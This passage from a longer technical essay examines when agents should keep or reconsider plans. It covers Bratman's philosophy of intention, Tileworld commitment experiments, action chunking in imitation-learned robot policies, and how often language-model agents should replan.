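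The committed robot avoids recalculating, and a noisy reading of the distance to A can't make it turn round. However, it misses any improvement that its conditions for reconsidering don't cover. If somebody set up a new delivery point for A one metre away, the robot with hysteresis would turn towards it and the committed robot would walk past. Dwell times and frozen schedules are simple commitments of this kind, in which the agent reconsiders at a set time.

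### Bratman's argument

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out the best-known defence of commitment in a 1987 book, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for artificial agents. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning takes time, and the world may change while an agent deliberates. No real agent can work out the best action afresh at every moment.
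2. Agents need to coordinate with their own later actions and with other people. Buying paint is useful only if somebody later does the painting.
3. Intentions make coordination cheaper because they filter options. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can take her attendance for granted, work out how to get there, and ignore whatever would prevent it.
4. The filter saves effort only if she doesn't keep reopening the decision, so her intentions should resist reconsideration.
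5. She can't foresee everything, so she also needs exceptions.

The second step draws on Bratman's account, in *Rational Planning Agency*, of how plans organize people's lives over time and with other people. The filter need not be very restrictive, because plans can leave details open. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book without specifying how to pay.

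Bratman and colleagues handle the exceptions with a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders an option that its plans would normally exclude. Their example is Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that brings a new tube for a broken screen. If Rosie finds that the screen only looks broken because somebody turned down the contrast, reconsidering saves an expensive part. But if the old tube can be repaired and doing so is only slightly better than replacing it, weighing the two options may take more time than the better choice saves.

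Suppose deliberation takes $c$ minutes and has probability $p$ of leading to a change that saves $g$ minutes. It is worth the time on average if $pg > c$. With $c = 5$, Rosie should ignore discoveries that save 20 minutes one time in ten, but reconsider after those that save 60 minutes one time in five. Both policies will sometimes be wrong. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that could always tell when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change without deliberating. They therefore judge an override by its results over many cases.

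Some philosophers think this overstates the importance of intentions. According to *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, resistance to reconsideration can be a by-product of the scheduling that any system needs if its reasoning takes time. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, wants theories of practical rationality to focus mainly on actions again, rather than on intentions.

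### Keeping a plan that looks worse

The argument so far covers an agent who does not reconsider her plan. Suppose she does reconsider it and concludes that another action would be better. She can no longer save the effort of deliberating, so keeping the plan seems irrational.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) considers someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. She knows that she will want more at the party and that she would regret drinking more. Richard Holton argued in 2009 that resolutions are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have. He thinks it can be reasonable not to reconsider a resolution, even if reconsidering would change one's mind. Bratman agrees that not reconsidering often helps but objects that people in such situations frequently do reconsider.

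Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990) also covers people who reconsider. A resolute agent picks the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out because she adopted it, with nothing to stop her later self from changing course. McClennen described this as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman replies that the morning self will be gone by the evening and can't respond if the evening self breaks the bargain. David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, proposed that one may keep a commitment, even when another action would now be better, if one can still expect to do better than if one had never made it.

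Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates these views. Somebody will pay you tonight if you now intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Let the payment be worth 100 and the illness cost 10:

| What happens | Total |
|---|---|
| You form the intention and drink | 90 |
| You form the intention but don't drink | 100 |
| You can't form the intention | 0 |

Tomorrow, drinking will be worse than not drinking, because it loses 10 and gains nothing. Gauthier's test still permits drinking, since 90 is more than 0, and a resolute agent would drink. Holton's defence of not reconsidering gives someone who has already done this sum no reason to drink.

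Bratman rejects drinking the toxin but wants to defend the person who sticks to one glass at a party. He argues that people care about governing their own lives over time, which can tip the balance towards keeping an earlier resolution. But a plan also extends to the time when the agent looks back on it. The partygoer would later be glad she kept her resolution, while the person who drank the toxin would regret it.

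This answer can leave you with nothing, because if you know that you won't drink, you may be unable to intend to. The government that wants people to believe it will never build a levee has a similar problem. With ordinary plans, the benefit comes from the action, so the toxin puzzle gives no reason to continue once the agent has found the plan worse than an alternative and doesn't expect to change her mind again.

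### Options that cannot be ranked

The case for commitment is stronger when the agent can't say which option is better. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He finds neither option better, but they aren't equally good either. A small advantage added to one option would settle a tie, but it might not settle this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls such options incommensurable.

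Suppose the young man decides to stay, then changes his mind without learning anything new. Bratman calls this *brute shuffling*. Each decision fits something he values, so neither looks like a mistake by itself.

The sequence can still leave him worse off. Say he has 100 francs and the journey to join up costs 50 each way. He can't rank staying with 100 francs against fighting with 50, so he goes. Then he can't rank fighting with 50 against being at home with nothing, so he returns. He is back with his mother and has lost all his money, although he never chose an option he considered worse.

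Hysteresis can't stop the man from shuffling between his options because he has no scores to compare. Adding the fare as a switching cost doesn't help either, since 50 francs is too little to decide the matter. A rule against reopening the question would stop him, and so would resolute choice. According to Bratman, shuffling makes the man less self-governing over time, and he can avoid it without acting against his values.

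Bratman treats the young man's concern for self-governance as one more reason to stay, but he doesn't claim that it always makes staying the better option. The choice may remain unrankable. The young man may also change his mind while still following a more general plan, such as honouring his loyalties. The loss of 100 francs is a reason not to go back and forth, but it doesn't show that a single change of mind is irrational.

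### Work finished and work remaining

Work already done on a project reduces the work that remains, which is a good reason to continue. People who stick to a half-finished project are still often accused of the *sunk-cost fallacy*, which means continuing because of time, money or effort they can't recover.

Suppose two projects are equally valuable and each takes 10 units of work. An agent has done 4 units on project 1 and none on project 2. Finishing project 1 takes 6 more units, while switching means 10 more, so the agent should continue. The 4 units matter only because they reduced the remaining work from 10 to 6. The answer can therefore change when the remaining work does:

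| What the agent learns after 4 units | Left on project 1 | Left on project 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6 | 10 | Project 1 |
| A shortcut halves project 2 | 6 | 5 | Project 2 |
| A fault adds 5 units to project 1 | 11 | 10 | Project 2 |

Someone who commits the fallacy counts the 4 units again, as a loss caused by switching. She would reject the shortcut because $5 + 4$ is more than 6, and she wouldn't switch until project 2 needed fewer than 2 units.

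Each unit finished on project 1 widens its lead by one, so an agent that compares only the work remaining on each project becomes harder to divert as it works. An agent that dithers, doing one unit on each project in turn, loses this advantage and finishes the first project after 19 units and the second after 20. If it did one project at a time, it would finish them after 10 and 20.

Bratman describes a related *snowball effect*, in which early steps create new reasons to continue. For example, buying a non-refundable plane ticket makes the planned trip cheaper from then on than an alternative that needs a new ticket. He also discusses Thomas Kelly's suggestion that it can be sensible to want one's earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain. Even if Kelly is right, this can't explain willpower in general, because a person may not yet have sacrificed anything for a resolution made that morning.

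### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers have used simulations to test how much an agent benefits from committing to a plan. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid where a robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear while the robot is thinking or moving.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version to compare three kinds of agent. A *bold* agent finished each plan before making another, a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every step, and a third agent reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, summarizes the result: bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (He would rather call the bold agents stubborn.)

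The cost of planning matters as much as the rate of change. Here is how many steps of its own time an agent needs to reach a hole ten moves away, if nothing changes on the way:

| Time to make a plan | Bold | Replans every 5 moves | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 | 50 |

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) ran bold and cautious agents with these four planning times on a grid 20 cells wide, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. At that speed, a hole lasted between about 9 and 34 of the agent's steps. A cautious agent that needed four steps to plan would never reach a hole ten moves away in time, and in the simulations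 longer planning times hurt the cautious agent most.

The bold agent outperformed the cautious agent when planning took no time, which is odd because replanning didn't delay the cautious agent. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when the world is unlikely to change, but this doesn't explain why checking the plan should do harm when the check takes no time.

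In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could build stockpiles. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate. The table gives the $t$ statistic, which is the difference in their average scores divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

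| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The advantage also grew and then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world the agent has few new options to ignore and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the time saved by ignoring options becomes more valuable, but eventually missing opportunities does more harm. At the highest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything. Commitment beyond a certain level brought no further benefit.

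Cautious agents overtook committed ones in the other experiments, but Pollack's never did. Her agents' reasoning took time, which may be why her results look more like those for time-consuming planning.

### Choosing when to deliberate

If an agent reconsiders at fixed intervals, a simple calculation shows how long they should be. Suppose deliberation takes $c$ steps, something makes the plan outdated once every $T$ steps on average, and each step on an outdated plan is wasted. An agent that deliberates every $n$ steps notices a change after $n/2$ steps on average. It therefore loses about

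$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{n}{2T}$$

steps for every step it takes, which is lowest at $n = \sqrt{2cT}$. With $c = 4$ and $T = 200$, it should deliberate every 40 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, or deliberation takes a quarter of the time, it should do so every 20.

Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide from its current situation. Following earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, they treat deliberation as an action with a value of its own:

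$$\text{value of deliberating} = \text{expected improvement in the next action} - \text{cost of the time}.$$

The agent deliberates if this value is positive. Calculating it exactly could take longer than the deliberation itself, so in the Tileworld they use a rough substitute. Let $d$ be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, $\bar d$ the average distance to a cell on the grid, and $n$ the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent reconsiders if

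$$d > \frac{\bar d}{n}.$$

With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, the agent reconsiders if the hole it is heading for is more than 5 steps away. As it gets nearer to that hole, more new holes have to appear before it reconsiders, as the argument about how much of the plan remains would suggest.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning time increased, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more often, whereas under the calculation for fixed intervals it should reconsider less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen while the agent is planning. But their substitute also doesn't count planning time as a loss, so the only effect of longer planning in it is that more new holes accumulate. And the agent didn't have to learn how quickly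 holes appear, because the researchers supplied the rate.

Cariani objects that the rule ignores how many points each hole is worth and how close the new ones are. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an excluded option looks sufficiently good in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. He does not think the agent should compare the overall merits of every option, since that would take almost as much effort as deliberating.

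Pollack and Ringuette's robot reconsiders its goal only if a new hole is worth more than its current one by a set number of points, say 30. This works like a switching margin on a single quantity, except that exceeding it only makes the robot deliberate, and it may still keep its old goal after taking the distances into account. However, if it needs only 10 more points to reach a target, it will ignore a 10-point hole right beside it and carry on towards a distant one worth 50. A second trigger for very close holes would catch this opportunity, but it would also make the robot stop to deliberate about many nearby holes that aren't worth the detour.

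## Action chunking in learned robot policies

Most of the remedies so far compare plans by a score, such as a distance or a reward. A robot that learns by copying people usually has no such score. Its program, called a policy, takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the movement that a person would probably have made. The robot can still dither, but it has no explicit destination that a switching margin could protect. Since 2023 the usual remedy has been to predict a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, and carry out several of them before predicting again.

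### Pauses and rival routes

In *behavioural cloning*, people steer a robot through a task many times, and engineers train a neural network to predict each action from what the sensors recorded just before it. The simplest version predicts one action, carries it out and predicts again. This method goes wrong wherever people acted differently in what looks like the same situation.

Pauses in demonstrations are a common case. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) describes a drawer-opening task in which the demonstrator stops for several steps at the handle before pulling. If every demonstrator waits nine steps and pulls on the tenth, all ten observations look alike, and nine are paired with the action "wait". A policy that always picks the most common action never pulls. One that samples actions in proportion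 to their frequency in the data waits nine steps on average, but has a 4 per cent chance of still waiting after 30. A chunk of ten actions that begins during the pause always includes the pull, because every recorded ten-action sequence that starts there does.

People also demonstrate the same task in different ways. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to catch a moving trolley after watching both left-handed and right-handed people do it. In the same way, half the demonstrators might pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. While the robot is still in the middle, a policy that draws a new action at each step changes sides about 25 times in 50 steps. If it draws chunks of 25 actions and carries them out in full, it changes sides at most once. In the noise theorem for the corridor robot, faulty readings caused such flips,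 but this policy can flip even with a perfect sensor because it draws its actions at random.

Chunks may also limit *compounding errors*. A small mistake takes the robot to a position that no demonstrator visited. The policy's next prediction tends to be worse there, which takes the robot further from the demonstrations. A policy that predicts less often has fewer chances to make an error worse.

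### ACT

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, brought the idea into robotics in its present form, together with the Diffusion Policy that Cheng Chi and colleagues published at about the same time. ACT controls a pair of robot arms in a system costing less than \$20,000. For most tasks it learned from 50 demonstrations. It runs as follows:

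1. Read four cameras and the present joint positions.
2. Predict target positions for all the joints and grippers at each of the next $k$ steps.
3. Store each prediction under the step it is meant for.
4. Collect every stored prediction for the present step. Up to $k$ of them exist, because earlier chunks covered this step too.
5. Move to their weighted average, and start again at the next step.

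Zhao and colleagues call the averaging *temporal ensembling*. The weights are

$$w_i = e^{-mi},$$

where $i = 0$ is the oldest prediction. The oldest therefore counts most, whereas ordinary smoothing favours the newest. With $m = 0.1$ and ten predictions, the oldest gets 15 per cent of the weight and the newest 6 per cent. A smaller $m$ brings in new observations faster. Without ensembling, the robot carries out all $k$ actions before it looks again, and it may jerk whenever a new chunk begins.

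Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length by training a separate policy for each $k$, with ensembling switched off. They averaged the results over two simulated tasks, each with human and scripted demonstrations. The success rate rose from 1 per cent at $k = 1$ to 44 per cent at $k = 100$, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. They attribute the fall to slower reactions and the difficulty of predicting such long sequences. Ensembling added much less, only 3.3 per cent. It lowered the score of another method, which copies actions directly from the demonstrations and so has no prediction errors to smooth out.

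On real robots, with 25 trials per task, ACT put a battery into a remote control in 96 per cent of trials and opened a small cup in 84 per cent, but threaded a velcro tie in only 20 per cent. A method that predicts one action at a time completed none of the six real tasks. The two methods also process images differently, so the test that varied chunk length is better evidence that chunking itself helps.

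ACT handles rival routes partly by training its network with an extra "style" variable that can account for differences between demonstrations. Without this variable, the success rate fell from 35.3 to 2 per cent for policies trained on human demonstrations, but barely changed for those trained on scripted ones. When the robot runs, ACT sets the variable to zero, so the same observation always produces the same chunk.

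According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot policy since ACT has used chunks. These policies include *vision-language-action models*, which build on networks trained on images and text and can follow written instructions.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose one chunk passes an obstacle on the left, at $-1$, and the next passes it on the right, at $+1$. Either would work, but their average is 0, where the obstacle is. Averaging more predictions only spreads the change over more steps. With the ten weights above, if every new chunk goes right after ten that went left, the average slides from $-1$ to $+1$ over ten steps and spends five of them within half a unit of the middle. (A squared penalty on changes to the plan has the same fault, since it also settles on a point between old and new.)

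Liu and colleagues tested averaging each new prediction equally with the previous one on seven simulated tasks. This was competitive on several tasks but did worse than no averaging on two. They suspect this was because successive chunks sometimes followed different strategies.

A diffusion policy can produce different chunks from the same observation because it starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in several passes until a plausible sequence of movements remains. Different starting numbers may lead to different routes. Chi and colleagues' policy carries out eight actions from each chunk and then generates a new one. Carrying out more would make the robot slower to react and carrying out fewer would give it more chances to change route, but neither change would make consecutive chunks agree.

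### Choosing a chunk that agrees with the last

Bidirectional Decoding, the method of Liu and colleagues, draws many chunks at every step and keeps one of them whole:

1. Draw $N$ chunks from the trained policy and $N$ from a weaker one, saved early in training.
2. Measure how far each chunk departs from the last chosen chunk $\hat a$ over the steps they share, with less weight on distant steps:

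$$L_B = \sum_{\tau} \rho^{\tau}\, \lVert a_{t+\tau} - \hat a_{t+\tau} \rVert .$$

3. From each group, keep the few chunks with the lowest $L_B$ as reference samples.
4. Give every chunk from the trained policy a second score, $L_F$, which is lower if the chunk is close to the good references and far from the weak ones.
5. Choose the chunk with the lowest $L_B + L_F$, carry out its first action and repeat.

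$L_B$ is a deviation penalty, but it only ranks complete chunks here, so the robot never follows a blend of two routes. If each of 16 draws goes left with probability one half, the chance that none does is 1 in 65,536. If the obstacle moves and the policy no longer produces the old route, no sampled chunk will match it and the robot can change sides.

Across the seven tasks, with 16 draws, the method improved on drawing a single chunk at every step by 32 per cent in relative terms. The table shows success rates for a different policy whose task was to push a T-shaped block into place, while random disturbances affected its movements:

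| Method | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out chunks without replanning | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| The same, with Bidirectional Decoding | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| Draw a new chunk at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Replanning before finishing a chunk raised scores when there was noise but lowered them otherwise. Bidirectional Decoding helped in every case, but without noise, replanning with it still scored about ten points less than finishing chunks. The method also doubled computing time, from 13 to 26 milliseconds for 16 draws.

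Liu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the information available to each policy. Partway through a long chunk, a policy is still acting on the observation from the start of the chunk, but its earlier actions show which strategy it chose. A policy that has just replanned has a more recent observation but may be unable to infer which strategy it was following. The researchers tested this on a line of states where the demonstrator pauses halfway. Chunks of ten actions reproduced the pauses best when no moves failed at random, chunks of five when one move in five failed, and single actions when two in five failed.

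In a test on a real robot, the target was a cup that someone pulled along on a string. Bidirectional Decoding succeeded twice as often as any alternative, though each method had only 20 trials.

### Computing the next chunk while moving

Drawing many chunks takes a lot of computation when the policy is a model with billions of parameters, and producing even one can take longer than the robot takes to make a movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a model with seven billion parameters that needs at least 321 milliseconds, while many robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds. The robot can stop and wait, but the pauses slow it down and make its motion unlike the training demonstrations. If it keeps moving during the calculation, the new chunk may not fit the position it has reached by then.

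Their method, *real-time chunking*, treats this like filling in a missing part of a picture. Let a chunk contain $H$ actions, let the robot begin a new calculation every $s$ steps, and let each calculation take $d$ steps:

1. Take an observation and begin to compute the next chunk while the robot carries on with the present one.
2. Fix the first $d$ actions of the new chunk to those of the old one, since the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
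3. For the later steps that the old chunk also covers, pull the new actions towards the old ones with a weight that fades with distance.
4. Leave the last $s$ actions free.
5. Switch to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

With $H = 16$, $d = 4$ and $s = 5$, the first four actions have weight 1. The weight falls to 0.71 at the fifth action, 0.19 at the eighth and 0.01 at the eleventh, and the last five have weight 0. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished chunk, measures its weighted difference from the old plan, and backpropagates through the network to find a correction that reduces the difference. The method works with existing diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies without retraining.

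The fading weights matter because fixing only the first few actions may not stop the rest of the chunk from taking another route. In simulations of 12 fast tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, Black and colleagues found that using fading weights worked better than fixing the start alone, particularly at short delays. Real-time chunking also beat Bidirectional Decoding, and its lead widened as the delay grew from zero to four steps. Temporal ensembling did poorly even without a delay.

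They then gave a two-armed robot six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and striking a match to light a candle. The vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ produced chunks of 50 actions, one for each 20 milliseconds. The delay was about 6 steps at first, then about 11 and 16 when they added 100 and 200 milliseconds. Over 480 trials they measured throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time:

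| Method | Original delay | With 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time chunking | Highest throughput | No loss |
| Stop and wait | Lower | Falls steadily with delay |
| Temporal ensembling | Lower | Violent swings trigger the robot's emergency stop |

Real-time chunking's lead over stopping and waiting was statistically significant only with the added delays. It also finished tasks sooner when the comparison left out the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Its clearest advantage in final score was on the candle task, the only one where the robot couldn't try again.

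The robot can still be slow to react to a surprise. If something happens just after one observation, the robot makes its next observation $s$ steps later and receives the new chunk $d$ steps after that. If it starts calculations as often as the delay allows, so that $s = d$, the reaction takes up to 240 milliseconds with a delay of 6 steps and 640 with a delay of 16. A robot that carries out 25 actions and then waits for a new chunk needs about 600 milliseconds at the original delay. Even when the new chunk arrives, its early actions remain tied to the old plan.

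Computing these corrections while the robot runs adds delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren et al., 2025) moves this work into training. For each training example, the network is given the first $d$ actions from the demonstration, where $d$ is a randomly chosen delay, and learns to predict only the rest. On the robot, it receives the $d$ actions already scheduled and continues from them. This cut the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. On a newer model, $\pi_{0.6}$, the training-time and run-time methods had similar success rates and speeds at building boxes and making espresso, and both were faster than stopping to wait for each new chunk.

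In simulation, the trained version did better at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones. It can only hold fixed the actions already due and can't pull later actions towards the old plan. Engineers also have to guess the likely delays before training. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also relies on training. It reports consistently better results than existing methods without extra computation on the robot, and its method can be combined with corrections made while the robot runs.

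### Why chunks help

Action chunking can prevent errors from compounding even if demonstrators never pause and all take the same route. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for robots that are stable without feedback from the policy. When such a robot follows a fixed series of commands, the effect of a small disturbance dies away.

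A simplified version shows the reason. Suppose a deviation from the demonstrated path shrinks by a fifth at each step, but every new prediction triples it because the policy reacts badly. If the robot predicts at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ each time. With $\ell$ steps between predictions, the factor is $3 \times 0.8^{\ell}$, which is below 1 if

$$\ell > \frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1/0.8)} \approx 4.9 .$$

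A chunk of five steps is enough, and the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The condition is the same as the one for average dwell time, with a new prediction in place of a switch. The robot must carry out the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first gives no such protection.

A robot arm often meets the stability condition because a fast inner controller steers each joint to its target position. For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues report that no change to the learning algorithm can rule out exponential growth of errors in the worst case. The demonstrations have to change instead, for example through disturbances to the expert's movements, so that the data include recoveries.

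Lazzati and colleagues questioned whether chunks need to be carried out as sequences at all. They tested a *delayed* policy, which predicts a single new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried choosing at random, at every step, one of the recent chunks and using its action for that step. The table gives success rates on two collections of simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark and two single tasks from Robomimic:

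| Tasks | One action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Averaged chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 42.2% |

On Libero, the delayed policy did about as well as chunking or better. A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained for Libero did just as well with a delay. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older observation comes from before the robot's latest mistakes, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In their worst-case analysis, errors over $T$ steps grow like $2^{T}$ for a one-step policy, but at most like $(k+1)^{T/k}$ with either chunks or a delay of $k$ steps. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, these are about $10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{10}$. For arms that closely follow position commands,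 errors grow much more slowly, and the gain is roughly a factor of $k$.

A fixed delay did worse than chunks on Robomimic, but a random delay made up most of the difference. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of several ages, and Lazzati and colleagues think using all of them reduces error, as combining several separately trained models does.

Lazzati and colleagues found little sign that recent chunks from their policies followed rival routes, and they write that diffusion policies seldom show such routes. If rival routes had been common, choosing among recent chunks at random should have made the robot swing between routes. Their finding doesn't contradict the averaging failures seen by Black and colleagues, whose simulated data came from six expert policies per task, with a different one chosen for each run. Whether a policy jumps between routes probably depends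 on how varied its demonstrations are. Averaging did far worse than random choice on Tool Hang, so it can do harm even when rival routes are rare.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors shrink within a chunk. He added a small error to an action and measured whether it grew or shrank, both when the robot finished the chunk and when it replanned immediately. Across 12 manipulation tasks, he could rarely say with confidence that the error shrank, and among the states where he could measure a clear rate, growth was common. Replanning seldom made a growing error shrink. If this holds for other policies, the stability that Zhang and colleagues assume is often missing, and preventing compounding errors can't be the whole reason that chunks work. It also means replanning sooner may not correct an error, even with a newer observation.

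## How often language-model agents should replan

A chunked robot policy makes a new prediction after a set number of steps, regardless of what has happened since the last one. An agent built on a language model can follow a similar schedule, but its plan is only text, so it can rewrite the plan at any time. The agent reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result and repeats. Many of these agents use a scheme called ReAct, in which the model reasons in writing before every action, which amounts to planning at every step. A designer could also ask for a plan every few steps, once at the start, or never, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which works best.

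### Planning every few steps

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, split the agent's work into three parts. At each step it decides whether to make a new plan, writes one if it decides to, and then chooses an action in the light of whichever plan it now has. A single model does all three, and it decides to plan simply by starting its output with a plan. A new plan is worth making if it improves on the old plan's expected reward by more than the cost of planning:

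$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}, \qquad C_{\text{noise}} = k_{\text{noise}}\, f\,(1 - \bar Q).$$

The first term is the penalty for the tokens (word fragments) the model writes, the second is for the delay, and the third is for instability, such as backtracking or swinging between subgoals. The instability penalty rises with the planning frequency $f$ and falls as the average plan quality $\bar Q$ improves.

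Paglieri and colleagues treated the formula as a concept. They never calculated the instability term or gave a value for $k_{\text{noise}}$. The term also penalizes frequent planning, not changes to the plan, so an agent that writes out the same mediocre plan at every step would receive the same penalty as one that reverses its plan every time.

They tested Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, in two text games that wait while the agent plans. In one, it had to find a target node in a graph while seeing only the part around it. The other was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. The agent planned never, at every step, or every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, with 100 random starts for each setting. In both games an intermediate frequency did best. These are the results for Crafter:

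| When the agent planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

When the agent planned at every step, it used more than three times as much text as when it planned every fourth step, and it scored hardly better than with no plan.

Paglieri and colleagues also counted how often the agent in the graph returned to the node it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. But the count is only indirect evidence of instability, because agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, and any agent has to backtrack to leave a dead end. Frequent planning also fills the model's input with text, which may distract it.

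The researchers also tried telling the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. So they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games of Crafter played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then practised the game using reinforcement learning. The trained agent scored 0.387, compared with the larger model's best of 0.379, and wrote 85 per cent fewer tokens.

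This comparison favours the small model, which had been trained on Crafter, whereas the large one had not. A better comparison is with the same small model after the same two training stages without plans, which scored 0.298. When the imitation stage was skipped, however, the agent that could plan scored lower (0.210) than the one that couldn't (0.274).

### Planning at every step

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, reached the opposite result with the same small model. Their agent writes a numbered plan for the whole task. After every action it leaves the completed steps alone and revises the remaining ones. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model first to follow plans, then to write good ones, and finally to do both together. They then varied how often the trained agent updated its plan in BabyAI, a grid world where it has to find and move objects:

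| Plan updated | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

The agent scored 15 percentage points lower and took longer routes when it updated only every five steps. Lu and colleagues explain that frequent updates let the agent correct an error before it leads to others.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the environment and judged whether the agent had succeeded. People checked 30 of its verdicts on this agent in BabyAI and agreed with all of them. A more serious problem is that the agent had received an updated plan after every step in training. At longer intervals, it had to act on a plan several steps old, which it had not done in training. The experiment shows that this agent depends on fresh plans, but an agent trained to follow each plan for five steps might have done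 much better at that interval.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict, but model size is not one of them, because Paglieri and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before training and found that it did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Task length doesn't explain much either. BabyAI tasks took about 16 steps, but the graph tasks were also short. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, planned every 16 steps on the graphs, it almost always planned only once.

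How much a wrong move sets an agent back could matter, since an agent that can retrace its steps loses little by changing plans. But neither study varied this, and an agent in BabyAI or the graph can usually recover from a bad move in a few more moves.

Plan quality is a better candidate. For agents that deliberate at fixed intervals, the best interval was $\sqrt{2cT}$ steps, where $c$ is the deliberation time and $T$ is the average life of a plan. In a game that pauses while the agent deliberates, $c$ can instead stand for the steps an agent wastes because its new plan is worse than the old one or contradicts it. If plans last 16 steps on average and each replanning wastes half a step, the agent should replan every four steps. If training reduces the waste to 1/32 of a step, the agent should replan at every step.

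The cost model can fit both results, but this is also a weakness, because it can fit almost any best replanning frequency as long as nobody measures the waste.

### Showing the model its last plan

The agents also used their old plans differently. The agent in *PilotRL* had to revise its existing plan, whereas Paglieri and colleagues showed the untrained model its last plan but asked for a new one. A robot benchmark separates the effect of the old plan from that of planning frequency.

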